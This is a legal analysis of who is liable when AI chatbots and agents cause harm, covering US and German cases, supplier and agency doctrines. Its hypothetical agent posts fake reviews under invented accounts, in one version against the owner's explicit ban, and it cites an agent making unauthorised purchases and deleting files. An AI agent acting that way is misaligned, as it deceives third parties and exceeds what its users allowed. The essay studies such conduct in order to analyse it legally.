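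Meta also argued in *Bouck* that it could not have known the adverts were fraudulent because software, not people, had reviewed them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Eric Goldman's blog criticises Seeborg for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine "knows" something. That question will matter a lot for agents, which often act when no human is watching.

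The *Bouck* plaintiffs won on immunity, but Seeborg dismissed their case on June 11, 2026. He relied on a federal statute that bars certain lawsuits that bring state-law claims about false statements that led people to buy shares. Meta argued that if it had helped to create the adverts, the lawsuit was really about such statements, and Seeborg agreed. Another judge of the same court followed him in two similar cases in July. So no court has yet decided whether Meta's tool wrote the text that the plaintiffs attribute to it.

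*Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 9, 2024), which is sometimes cited for the opposite view, offers little guidance on text that a model writes, because it concerned moderation, which means deciding what to do with other people's posts. The court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate content, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. All of these decisions come from one trial court, and none binds other courts.

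The courts did not rule on Section 230 in the best-known chatbot cases. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely connected him to an embezzlement scheme. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, explains that OpenAI chose not to raise Section 230. OpenAI won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot claimed that the product was defectively designed, which avoided a dispute about publishing. The judge let the case proceed in May 2025 and remarked that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

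Tran explains OpenAI's silence as strategic, since AI companies benefit from the possibility that both the First Amendment and Section 230 protect them, and a test case could end that possibility. The two defences are also in tension, because the more a company describes a chatbot's answers as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that another person provided them. Tran also wrote in April 2026 that nobody had ever materially raised Section 230 over AI-generated text, which overlooks *Bouck*, decided three weeks earlier.

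### The German rulings

German courts have no equivalent of Section 230, so they have dealt more directly with who is responsible for an output. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it reproduced large parts of the lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines.

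OpenAI argued that the user is responsible for what a prompt produces. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the model and designed it, while the prompts had not specified any content. To decide who had made the copies, the court applied the criminal-law concept of *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. It held that OpenAI had this control and that merely triggering an output does not transfer it to the user. Control could pass to a user who provokes the output, but the court did not have to decide what would count as provocation. It also rejected a comparison with online radio recorders, where German law treats the user as the one making the copy. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher regional court.

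Nobody in the GEMA case claimed that the model had composed the lyrics. Songwriters had written them, and the court still held OpenAI responsible for reproducing them. Control over an output is therefore a different test from authorship, and a more useful one when the harmful part of an output is a copy. (Section 230 would not have helped OpenAI in the United States either, because it excludes intellectual property claims.)

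On May 28, another chamber of the same court, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for their online shop's name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary beginning "Yes". The summary stated that the business was known for dubious practices and connected it to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

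The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because the AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. "Above all", it had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court therefore refused to apply the EU exemption for hosts.

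Google replied that users could check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it, and compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. It added, in a version of Volokh's argument, that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, some victims would have no adequate remedy.

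The ruling is only an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but does not award damages. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. The court also did not decide whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. Google maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

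Four days later, a Berlin court came close to adopting Google's view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court refused an injunction, finding that a reasonably attentive user sees the summaries as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. It held that material published by third parties determines the summary, and that Google does not steer it.

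The legal questions differed, because the Berlin case concerned a trademark, which a company infringes only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. In that case, other websites had compared the perfumes with the imitations, whereas in the Munich case no linked page had connected the publishers to the dubious companies. Both outcomes therefore fit the answer to "Summarise these pages", that the source is responsible for what the summary carries over and the company for what it adds. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. If a summary depended only on what third parties had published, as LG Berlin II held, the false connection in the Munich case could not have appeared. But the Munich court's first reason, that Google used its own words and structure, would make the company responsible even for an accurate summary of somebody else's libel, which is well beyond where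 EFF draws the line.

In both Munich cases the defendant had both built the model and run the service. In the coffee-grinder case these are separate companies, and the court's reasons could make either one responsible: the developer because it chose the training data and designed the model, or the provider because it introduced the AI and offered it to the public. An American provider could even argue that the false sentence came from "another information content provider", the developer whose model it rents.

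### From words to acts

Much of what agents do is not publishing, so Section 230 hardly applies to it. If an agent deletes a customer's files, enters a computer without permission or sends money to the wrong account, the victim is complaining about that act rather than about published material. A command to delete a folder is text, but the harm comes from the computer carrying it out. A rough test is whether the claim would survive if no human had ever read the words. A libel claim would fail this test, while a claim over the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without permission would pass.

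Purchases by AI agents will become common. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, notes that Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that buy things for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for unwanted purchases. Section 230 offers Visa little protection here, because an unwanted purchase is not information that somebody else provided.

A single task can involve both kinds of claim. The coffee shop's agent published a false sentence about the rival, which raises the arguments about authorship. It also opened a dozen accounts under made-up names. The review site could object to the accounts even if every review were true, and Section 230 would hardly affect that claim. Lawyers will sometimes try to present a complaint about publishing as one about conduct, so judges will have to look at what caused the harm. A provider whose agent only posts text that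 the user wrote still has a good argument for immunity, even if the agent took many steps to post it.

The distinction between enabling and contributing still helps to assign responsibility for acts, but it no longer stops a claim at the outset. The three prompts have close equivalents here. An agent told to delete a named folder carries out the user's choice, much as it would repeat the user's sentence. An agent told to delete the out-of-date files on a list applies someone else's standard and may misapply it. An agent that is told to free up space on a server and deletes a client's only archive has chosen that archive itself.

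The Munich court's question about control suits these cases better than the American question about authorship, since deleting files creates no text to attribute to an author. But answering it would not settle who is liable. A provider that contributed almost nothing would still have to defend the claim on its merits, and one whose agent chose the archive could still win if it had taken reasonable care. The user who set the task and the deployer who gave the agent permission to delete files would also have to explain their part in the loss.

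## Supplying a tool that others misuse

A provider without immunity can still argue that it only supplied a tool that somebody else misused. This differs from the argument of a conduit, such as a telegraph company, which carries the harmful message itself. The maker of a video recorder only supplies a product that makes the misuse possible, and may never hear from the buyer again.

The supplier's defence has four premises: the product has substantial lawful uses, the user chooses an unlawful use, the supplier does not know of that use, and the supplier does not encourage it. Most of the American law on these premises comes from copyright cases about copying machines and file-sharing. A supplier that can establish all four usually avoids liability, so the hard cases involve suppliers that can establish only two or three.

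### From the Betamax to file-sharing

The premise about lawful uses comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney sued over Sony's Betamax home video recorder, arguing that viewers infringed copyright by taping broadcasts and that Sony had given them the means. Copyright lawyers call liability for helping someone else infringe "contributory". The Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Borrowing a rule from patent law, it held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the children's presenter Mr. Rogers testified in favour of letting families tape his show. Sony knew that some buyers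 would infringe but could not know which ones.

The premise that the user chooses the unlawful use is related to the volitional-act rule, under which a direct infringer must have committed the act of copying. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), the court held that an internet access company was not a direct infringer when its computers automatically copied a user's posts of Scientology texts. In *Cablevision* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its servers, and the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. The court contrasted a machine that automatically carries out a command with a human employee who operates a copier on request.

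An AI agent fits neither description, because it is legally a machine but, like the employee, receives a request and works out what to copy.

The premise about encouragement is the oldest. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a film company liable when theatres showed its unauthorised *Ben Hur* film, because the company had advertised the film to them for that use. The modern version came from lawsuits over music-sharing. Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that it could be liable for failing to use that index to block infringing files. Napster could not comply with the resulting injunction and shut down. Grokster and StreamCast then distributed file-sharing software with no central index, so they had no control over what people did with it. They argued that *Sony* protected them.

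In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against two file-sharing companies on a theory of inducement. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device has lawful uses. The Court relied on evidence that the companies had courted former Napster users, had built no filters, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. It added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

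Outside copyright, the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court ruled for the companies. It held that an aider and abettor must consciously and culpably participate in a wrongful act to help it succeed, and that the companies had not done so in the attack. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that the help must go to the specific wrong rather than to an "enterprise" in general.

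### *Cox v. Sony*

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, the supplier had some knowledge of the misuse. Cox provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that somebody had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

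The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company bears contributory liability for what its customers infringe "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- The provider "induced the infringement", which means that it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
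- The service "is tailored to that infringement", which means that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it satisfies neither. A copyright defendant facing a contributory claim therefore no longer needs the premise about knowledge. For over fifty years, appeals courts had also held defendants liable if they knew of an infringement and "materially" contributed to it, and Ochoa reads *Cox* as apparently abolishing that test. (In those cases the phrase meant substantial help. It did not mean, as it does under *Roommates.com*, that the defendant had helped supply the unlawful element.)

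Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. In her example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, can be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot. Cox's knowledge was much vaguer, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

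Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and has to decide whether to keep serving a customer after learning that the customer is infringing.

The decision interprets only copyright law. Under a 1982 trademark precedent, which the Court did not mention in *Cox*, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to attack that standard too. The coffee-grinder rival is complaining about a false statement, so *Cox* would not decide that dispute, although the provider's lawyers would certainly cite *Cox*.

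In copyright law, the effect on AI companies was immediate. By June, the *New York Times* had dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

### The Rytr case

The closest real case to the coffee-grinder example involves Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing service. It offered more than 40 tools for drafting text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One of them, "Testimonial & Review", generated a product review from a few keywords or just the product's name. A $29 monthly subscription let users generate unlimited text, including reviews.

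In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive and of offering a tool that was unfair to consumers. Rytr settled, and the final order, dated December 16, 2024, banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners had approved the case 3–2 along party lines. It was the only case in the FTC's AI sweep that they did not approve unanimously, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*.

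The best argument for the order is the complaint's allegation that Rytr's tool produced reviews containing "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input". If someone types the name of a face cream and receives an account of how it cleared up a rash, the software has supplied the false claim, which is very close to material contribution in Kozinski's sense. The complaint also alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and few honest customers would write that many.

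*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) makes the best argument against the FTC's theory. If a company breaks the law by selling something that a customer could use to deceive, Ferguson wrote, then so do the makers of pencils, paper, printers and word processors. An honest customer could use Rytr for a first draft and correct its errors. The FTC had not identified a single published review written with Rytr, let alone one that had deceived a buyer. Lekas, writing for the software industry group SIIA, thought this was the first time the FTC had used the theory against a product that was neither inherently deceptive nor useful only for deception.

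Ferguson accepted that the FTC can pursue the supplier of a product with lawful uses if the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another seller, knew that the seller was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. He is stricter with suppliers on this point than the Supreme Court was in *Cox*.

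In December 2025 Ferguson, by then chairman, and the only other commissioner voted to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which supplying the means of deception is unlawful: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know of the customer's plans. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them, and no court ruled on the theory behind it. The review was also political, since President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

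The original majority was probably right about what the tool contributed, but it had no evidence of an actual deception. The coffee shop's agent would provide that evidence. Rytr produced a draft, and a person had to copy it, decide whether it was true, and post it. Both dissenting commissioners, Ferguson and Holyoak, relied on that step, and Holyoak noted that users could review and modify the drafts. The coffee shop's agent opens the accounts and posts the reviews overnight without anyone editing them, and the provider may have records of the posts.

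### An agent on the provider's computers

Most people use an agent that a provider runs on its own machines. The provider can easily show that the agent has lawful uses, such as filing expenses and booking flights. But a court may judge a single feature rather than the whole product. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided in May 2026, authors sued over scripts that NVIDIA had allegedly included in its AI toolkit to download a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA replied that the toolkit as a whole was a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose agent would pass this test, but an add-on that only wrote customer testimonials for businesses might fail it.

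Who picks the unlawful use depends on the task. The owner picked it in version A, but in version B the owner picked only a goal and the agent picked the fake reviews. A Betamax could not make that kind of choice, because it taped only what its owner set it to tape. Whether the owner in version B should have expected the fake reviews is a separate question, about foreseeability.

*Cablevision* partly supports the provider, because the case established that a company does not commit an act merely by owning the computer that performs it. But the customer in that case chose the programme. The makers of Hailuo, a Chinese online video generator, could not rely on such a precise choice by their users. Disney and two other studios sued them for copying characters and alleged that the videos included costumes, backgrounds and accessories "beyond what was specified in the prompt." In May 2026 a federal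 judge allowed claims of direct and secondary infringement to proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a user sets a lawful goal and the agent infringes on its own, every theory of copyright liability fails. The user did not volitionally copy anything, did not know about the infringement, and could not supervise it, while the developer can cite *Sony* in its defense. This argument is persuasive about the user but less so about a provider that runs the agent, because the provider, unlike the user, can often supervise it.

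That ability also weakens the provider's claim that it did not know about the misuse. Cox knew only that somebody had misused a connection. An agent's provider can keep the instructions, the model's output and every tool call, all tied to one account, unless it has promised customers not to. But a provider with millions of customers will not read most of these records, so it will not know what most of the agents did. Under *Sony* and *Taamneh*, a general awareness that some customers misuse a product is not enough for liability.

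A complaint changes this, because the provider then knows which customer, agent and deception are involved. Suppose the rival sends the provider links to the reviews, and the provider lets the agent carry on. Under the *Cox* majority's rule, that still would not show intent. Under Ferguson's standard, it probably would make the provider responsible, and Sotomayor's gun example supports the same conclusion. One trial court has already applied *Cox* less strictly to a defendant accused of ignoring complaints. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a photographer who said that Twitter had done nothing about more than 100 takedown notices. The judge let the case continue, noting that the company Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the *Cox* decision, because ignoring a notice is not a specific act that encourages infringement.

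Encouragement will often take the form of advertising. Hailuo's makers had marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' characters in adverts. The judge held that this was enough to plead inducement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). If the coffee shop's provider advertised five-star ratings with no need to wait for customers, it would be open to a similar claim.

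### How much continuing control matters

The provider's control and how it earns money also matter for vicarious liability, a separate copyright doctrine that requires no knowledge or intent. It applies to a defendant that has the right and ability to supervise an infringement and a direct financial interest in it. *Cox* did not formally change this doctrine. The appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online.

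Many agent providers charge by use, so they earn more with every step an agent takes, including the steps in producing a fake review. This is of limited help to a plaintiff. Some of Cox's heaviest infringers also paid more, for extra data, but the appeals court still wanted evidence that customers had come to Cox or paid more because they could infringe. A provider that charges the same for honest and dishonest work can likewise argue that customers didn't choose it or pay more because they could misuse its agent. Plaintiffs seem discouraged too. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, reports that publishers led by Concord voluntarily dropped their vicarious liability claim, even though the Supreme Court had not ruled on that doctrine.

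The continuing-control objection to the supplier's defence is that an agent's provider is still performing the service while the harm happens. Sony could not have stopped a viewer from taping a film, but the provider can stop an agent between one fake review and the next. This makes the provider look more like a contractor doing a job than a shop that sold a tool.

Cox won even though it also had a continuing relationship with its customers. But its only real sanction was to cut off a whole connection, which might serve a family, a hospital or a university hall. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their services. An agent's provider, however, can block a single action without interrupting the rest of the customer's work. Under current law, this control does not by itself make the provider liable, but it makes the video recorder a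 poor comparison and inaction after a specific complaint much harder to excuse.

A good argument against giving control too much weight is that a company held responsible because it can watch and intervene has a reason to stop watching. Prodigy faced that incentive over its message boards, and Grokster and StreamCast built their software without the kind of central index that had led to Napster's shutdown. Penalizing control could leave the public with agents that nobody can switch off.

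### A model on the user's own machine

Developers can give up control over how a model is used by releasing it as an open-weight model. They publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. The developer cannot see or block requests to the downloaded copies, and withdrawing the download does not remove copies people already have.

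Suppose the coffee shop's owner runs the agent on a model stored on the shop's own computer. The developer is in much the same position as Sony because it knows some people will misuse the model but not who they are, and it cannot intervene. *Taamneh* would make it very difficult to show that the developer consciously took part in this particular deception.

The premise about the user's choice is no stronger in version B, though, because the agent still picks the fake reviews, regardless of whose computer it runs on. The open-weight developer has a better defence because it has less knowledge and control, even though its model may have contributed the same false sentence. This is a bad result for the rival, since the shop may be the only remaining defendant with any connection to the agent's work that night.

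A developer that encourages misuse can be liable even if it no longer controls the tool. Grokster lost because it encouraged copyright infringement, even though it had no control over its software after distribution. A developer that promoted an open-weight model as a way to flood review sites could lose for the same reason. Releasing a model with weak safeguards is more ambiguous. A court could treat the weak safeguards, like Grokster's missing filters, as evidence of the developer's intent, but not as sufficient proof by themselves. The developer might also argue that users can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model anyway.

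Control depends on who runs the model. If the software company in the coffee-grinder case downloads an open-weight model and offers an agent built on it as an online service, the company can watch the agent and stop it, so the developer's inability to do so does not excuse the company.

### Would this put an end to general-purpose tools?

Ferguson's list of pencils and printers is the most familiar objection to holding suppliers responsible. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson was still describing agents as tools in September 2026. Napster's shutdown gives the objection some historical support. Ferguson also objected on free-speech grounds, warning that the FTC's theory would let the government ban Microsoft Word because somebody might type a fake review in it.

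This objection is convincing against a rule that makes suppliers liable for every possible misuse. But a supplier can be responsible on much narrower grounds: it encouraged the unlawful use, it built a feature with no other purpose, or, outside copyright, it kept serving a customer it knew was deceiving people. None of these grounds would make a stationer liable for selling pencils to the public, and Ferguson accepts versions of the last two. File-sharing also continued after *Grokster*. The users in *Cox* were sharing music through BitTorrent, another system for exchanging files directly, eight or nine years after Grokster lost.

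The pencil comparison also assumes that the tool adds nothing to the content, but a model can invent false details, such as the rash that the face cream supposedly cured. One can consistently hold the model's provider responsible for those details without holding stationers responsible for what their customers write.

The objection is strongest against a general duty to monitor. A provider that had to check every action of every agent might restrict its product to a few safe tasks or charge more than a small shop could afford, and customers who wanted privacy would have good reason to complain. A duty to act on specific complaints is much less burdensome, and European hosts already have one. However, it would not prevent the rival from losing business before anybody complained.

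## Instrument, legal agent or independent actor

The supplier's defence treats an AI agent as a product that somebody else uses. But an AI agent can also resemble an assistant working for the user, or a stranger making its own decisions, and each description leads to a different defendant. If the agent is an instrument, its acts count as the acts of whoever uses it. If it resembles a legal agent, such as an employee or a broker, the person it works for (the principal) is responsible for what it does within the task. If it is an independent actor, its acts break the link between the harm and the people who supplied or used it, as an adult's free decision to commit a crime often does.

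The choice matters most when the agent departs from its instructions. In version C of the coffee-grinder case, the owner forbade fake reviews and the agent posted them anyway. If the agent is an instrument, the owner counts as having posted them. If it is like an employee, a court would ask whether posting them was part of the job. If it is an independent actor, the rival may have nobody to sue.

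Yao classifies interactions rather than systems, as pure tool use, collaborative planning or "autonomous drift". The same agent could therefore serve as a tool in one task and drift autonomously in the next.

### What lawyers mean by an agent

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons. American courts often take its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides the definition into four elements: the principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it, the agent acts on the principal's behalf, the principal has control, and the agent agrees or does what the principal asked.

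An AI agent might seem to meet all four, but strictly speaking it is not a legal agent, because a legal agent must first be a person. The Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that a malfunction nobody anticipated does not turn a program into an agent. It addressed much simpler software, but no later Restatement has replaced it.

Courts could still apply the rules of agency by analogy and update them as cases arise. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for this approach because nobody can foresee enough of the complications to design a complete framework in advance.

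The most important rule to borrow would be vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for harm that an employee causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A client is usually not liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. Chang explains that the difference depends on whether the hiring party has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work, even if it rarely uses that right. The user of an AI agent sets a goal and leaves the method open, as a contractor's client does. But the user can usually also interrupt the agent, narrow its permissions or rewrite its instructions mid-task, which is closer to an employer's position.

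An employer can be liable for harm caused by an act it had forbidden. In the English case *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other companies' buses. One driver obstructed a competitor's bus anyway and damaged it. The company had to pay because the driver had been doing its work, though badly, and for its benefit. By analogy, the shop's owner could be liable in version C, since the agent posted the reviews to do the job the owner had given it. Version D is harder because the agent was following a stranger's instruction, although the shop would have benefited.

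The analogy between AI agents and human employees is incomplete in a way that hurts victims. An employee who wrongs someone is personally liable along with the employer, so the victim can sue both. An AI agent has no money and cannot be a defendant, so under agency law the victim can sue only the person or company it acts for.

### How software makes contracts

Contract law worked around the requirement that an agent be a person well before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent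 can also form a contract with a human.

Programs can form a contract without having legal status, because the contract is between the people or companies using them. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since a tool has "no independent volition of its own." They add that artificial intelligence might one day let such programs act autonomously and not just automatically, in which case courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent."

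Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist without human review, but it doesn't establish that the user authorised a particular purchase. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs that Geoffrey Fowler had never told it to buy, the shop received an ordinary order from Fowler's account. UETA's rule for mistakes covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't clearly help a customer whose own agent made the mistake. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it is also unsettled whether a consumer has notice of a website's terms, or consents to them, when the consumer's agent accepts them.

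UETA also covers only transactions. The coffee-grinder rival made no contract, so its claim depends on how courts assign responsibility for harm.

### An airline disowns its chatbot

The best-known attempt to treat an AI system as an independent actor failed in a dispute over about 650 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

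In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This was an odd argument, because principals are usually liable for their agents. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. The Munich court later gave Google much the same answer about its links.

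*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt* as an authority on a deployer's responsibility for an automated agent. The case gives only modest support for holding deployers responsible, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the chatbot only answered questions. Rivers also found that Air Canada itself had been negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision therefore leaves open whether a deployer that took every reasonable precaution would be liable.

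### Perplexity and the user's browser

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned whose act it is when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and declined to include a label in Comet's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

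In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant off Amazon. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticised the judge for not considering whether the assistant was more like a browser or a human helper using borrowed credentials, or whether agency law was relevant.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. It held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it was the user who accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for browsing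 with an assistant.

Calling the assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. Perplexity's servers determined each click, so one could say that Perplexity and the user were operating it together. The court chose the user because the user's computer contacted Amazon. That is a reasonable reading of "access" but a poor general measure of responsibility, since moving the browser onto Perplexity's servers could change the answer without changing what the user asked for or what Amazon experienced. If the coffee shop's agent reaches the review site from the provider's servers, the provider could not count on the same result.

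The judges seem to have been aware of this, writing that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, including tort. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what providers do to help their users, and that a provider that crosses some "currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service against its customers, so a user who defeats a hacking claim might still be liable for breach of contract.

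On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the software industry group SIIA supported the request. SIIA argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what it does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. The court denied the request on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

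### Workday as the employer's agent

A software company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, but it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for northern California, let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected an alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. The agent theory rested on the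 allegation that Workday's customers had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to its software. Lin wrote, in a sentence Chang quotes, that the software was participating in the decision rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth."

The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

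The theory is weakest on control. An employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor than a company working under the employer's direction. Chang replies that an employer keeps the right of control because it can reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract. This fits the Restatement, which allows for agents who exercise professional judgment, but it is less convincing as a description of what happens when software rejects an applicant within minutes and nobody at the employer opens the file.

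Chang would distinguish a vendor like Workday from one that supplies a database without scoring anyone. This distinction closely resembles the one between a neutral tool and a material contributor, although it comes from employment law rather than from Section 230.

Workday has spent much of 2026 trying to narrow the case. In January it argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected that argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal early. Its attempt to get rid of claims under California law failed in June because its headquarters are in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

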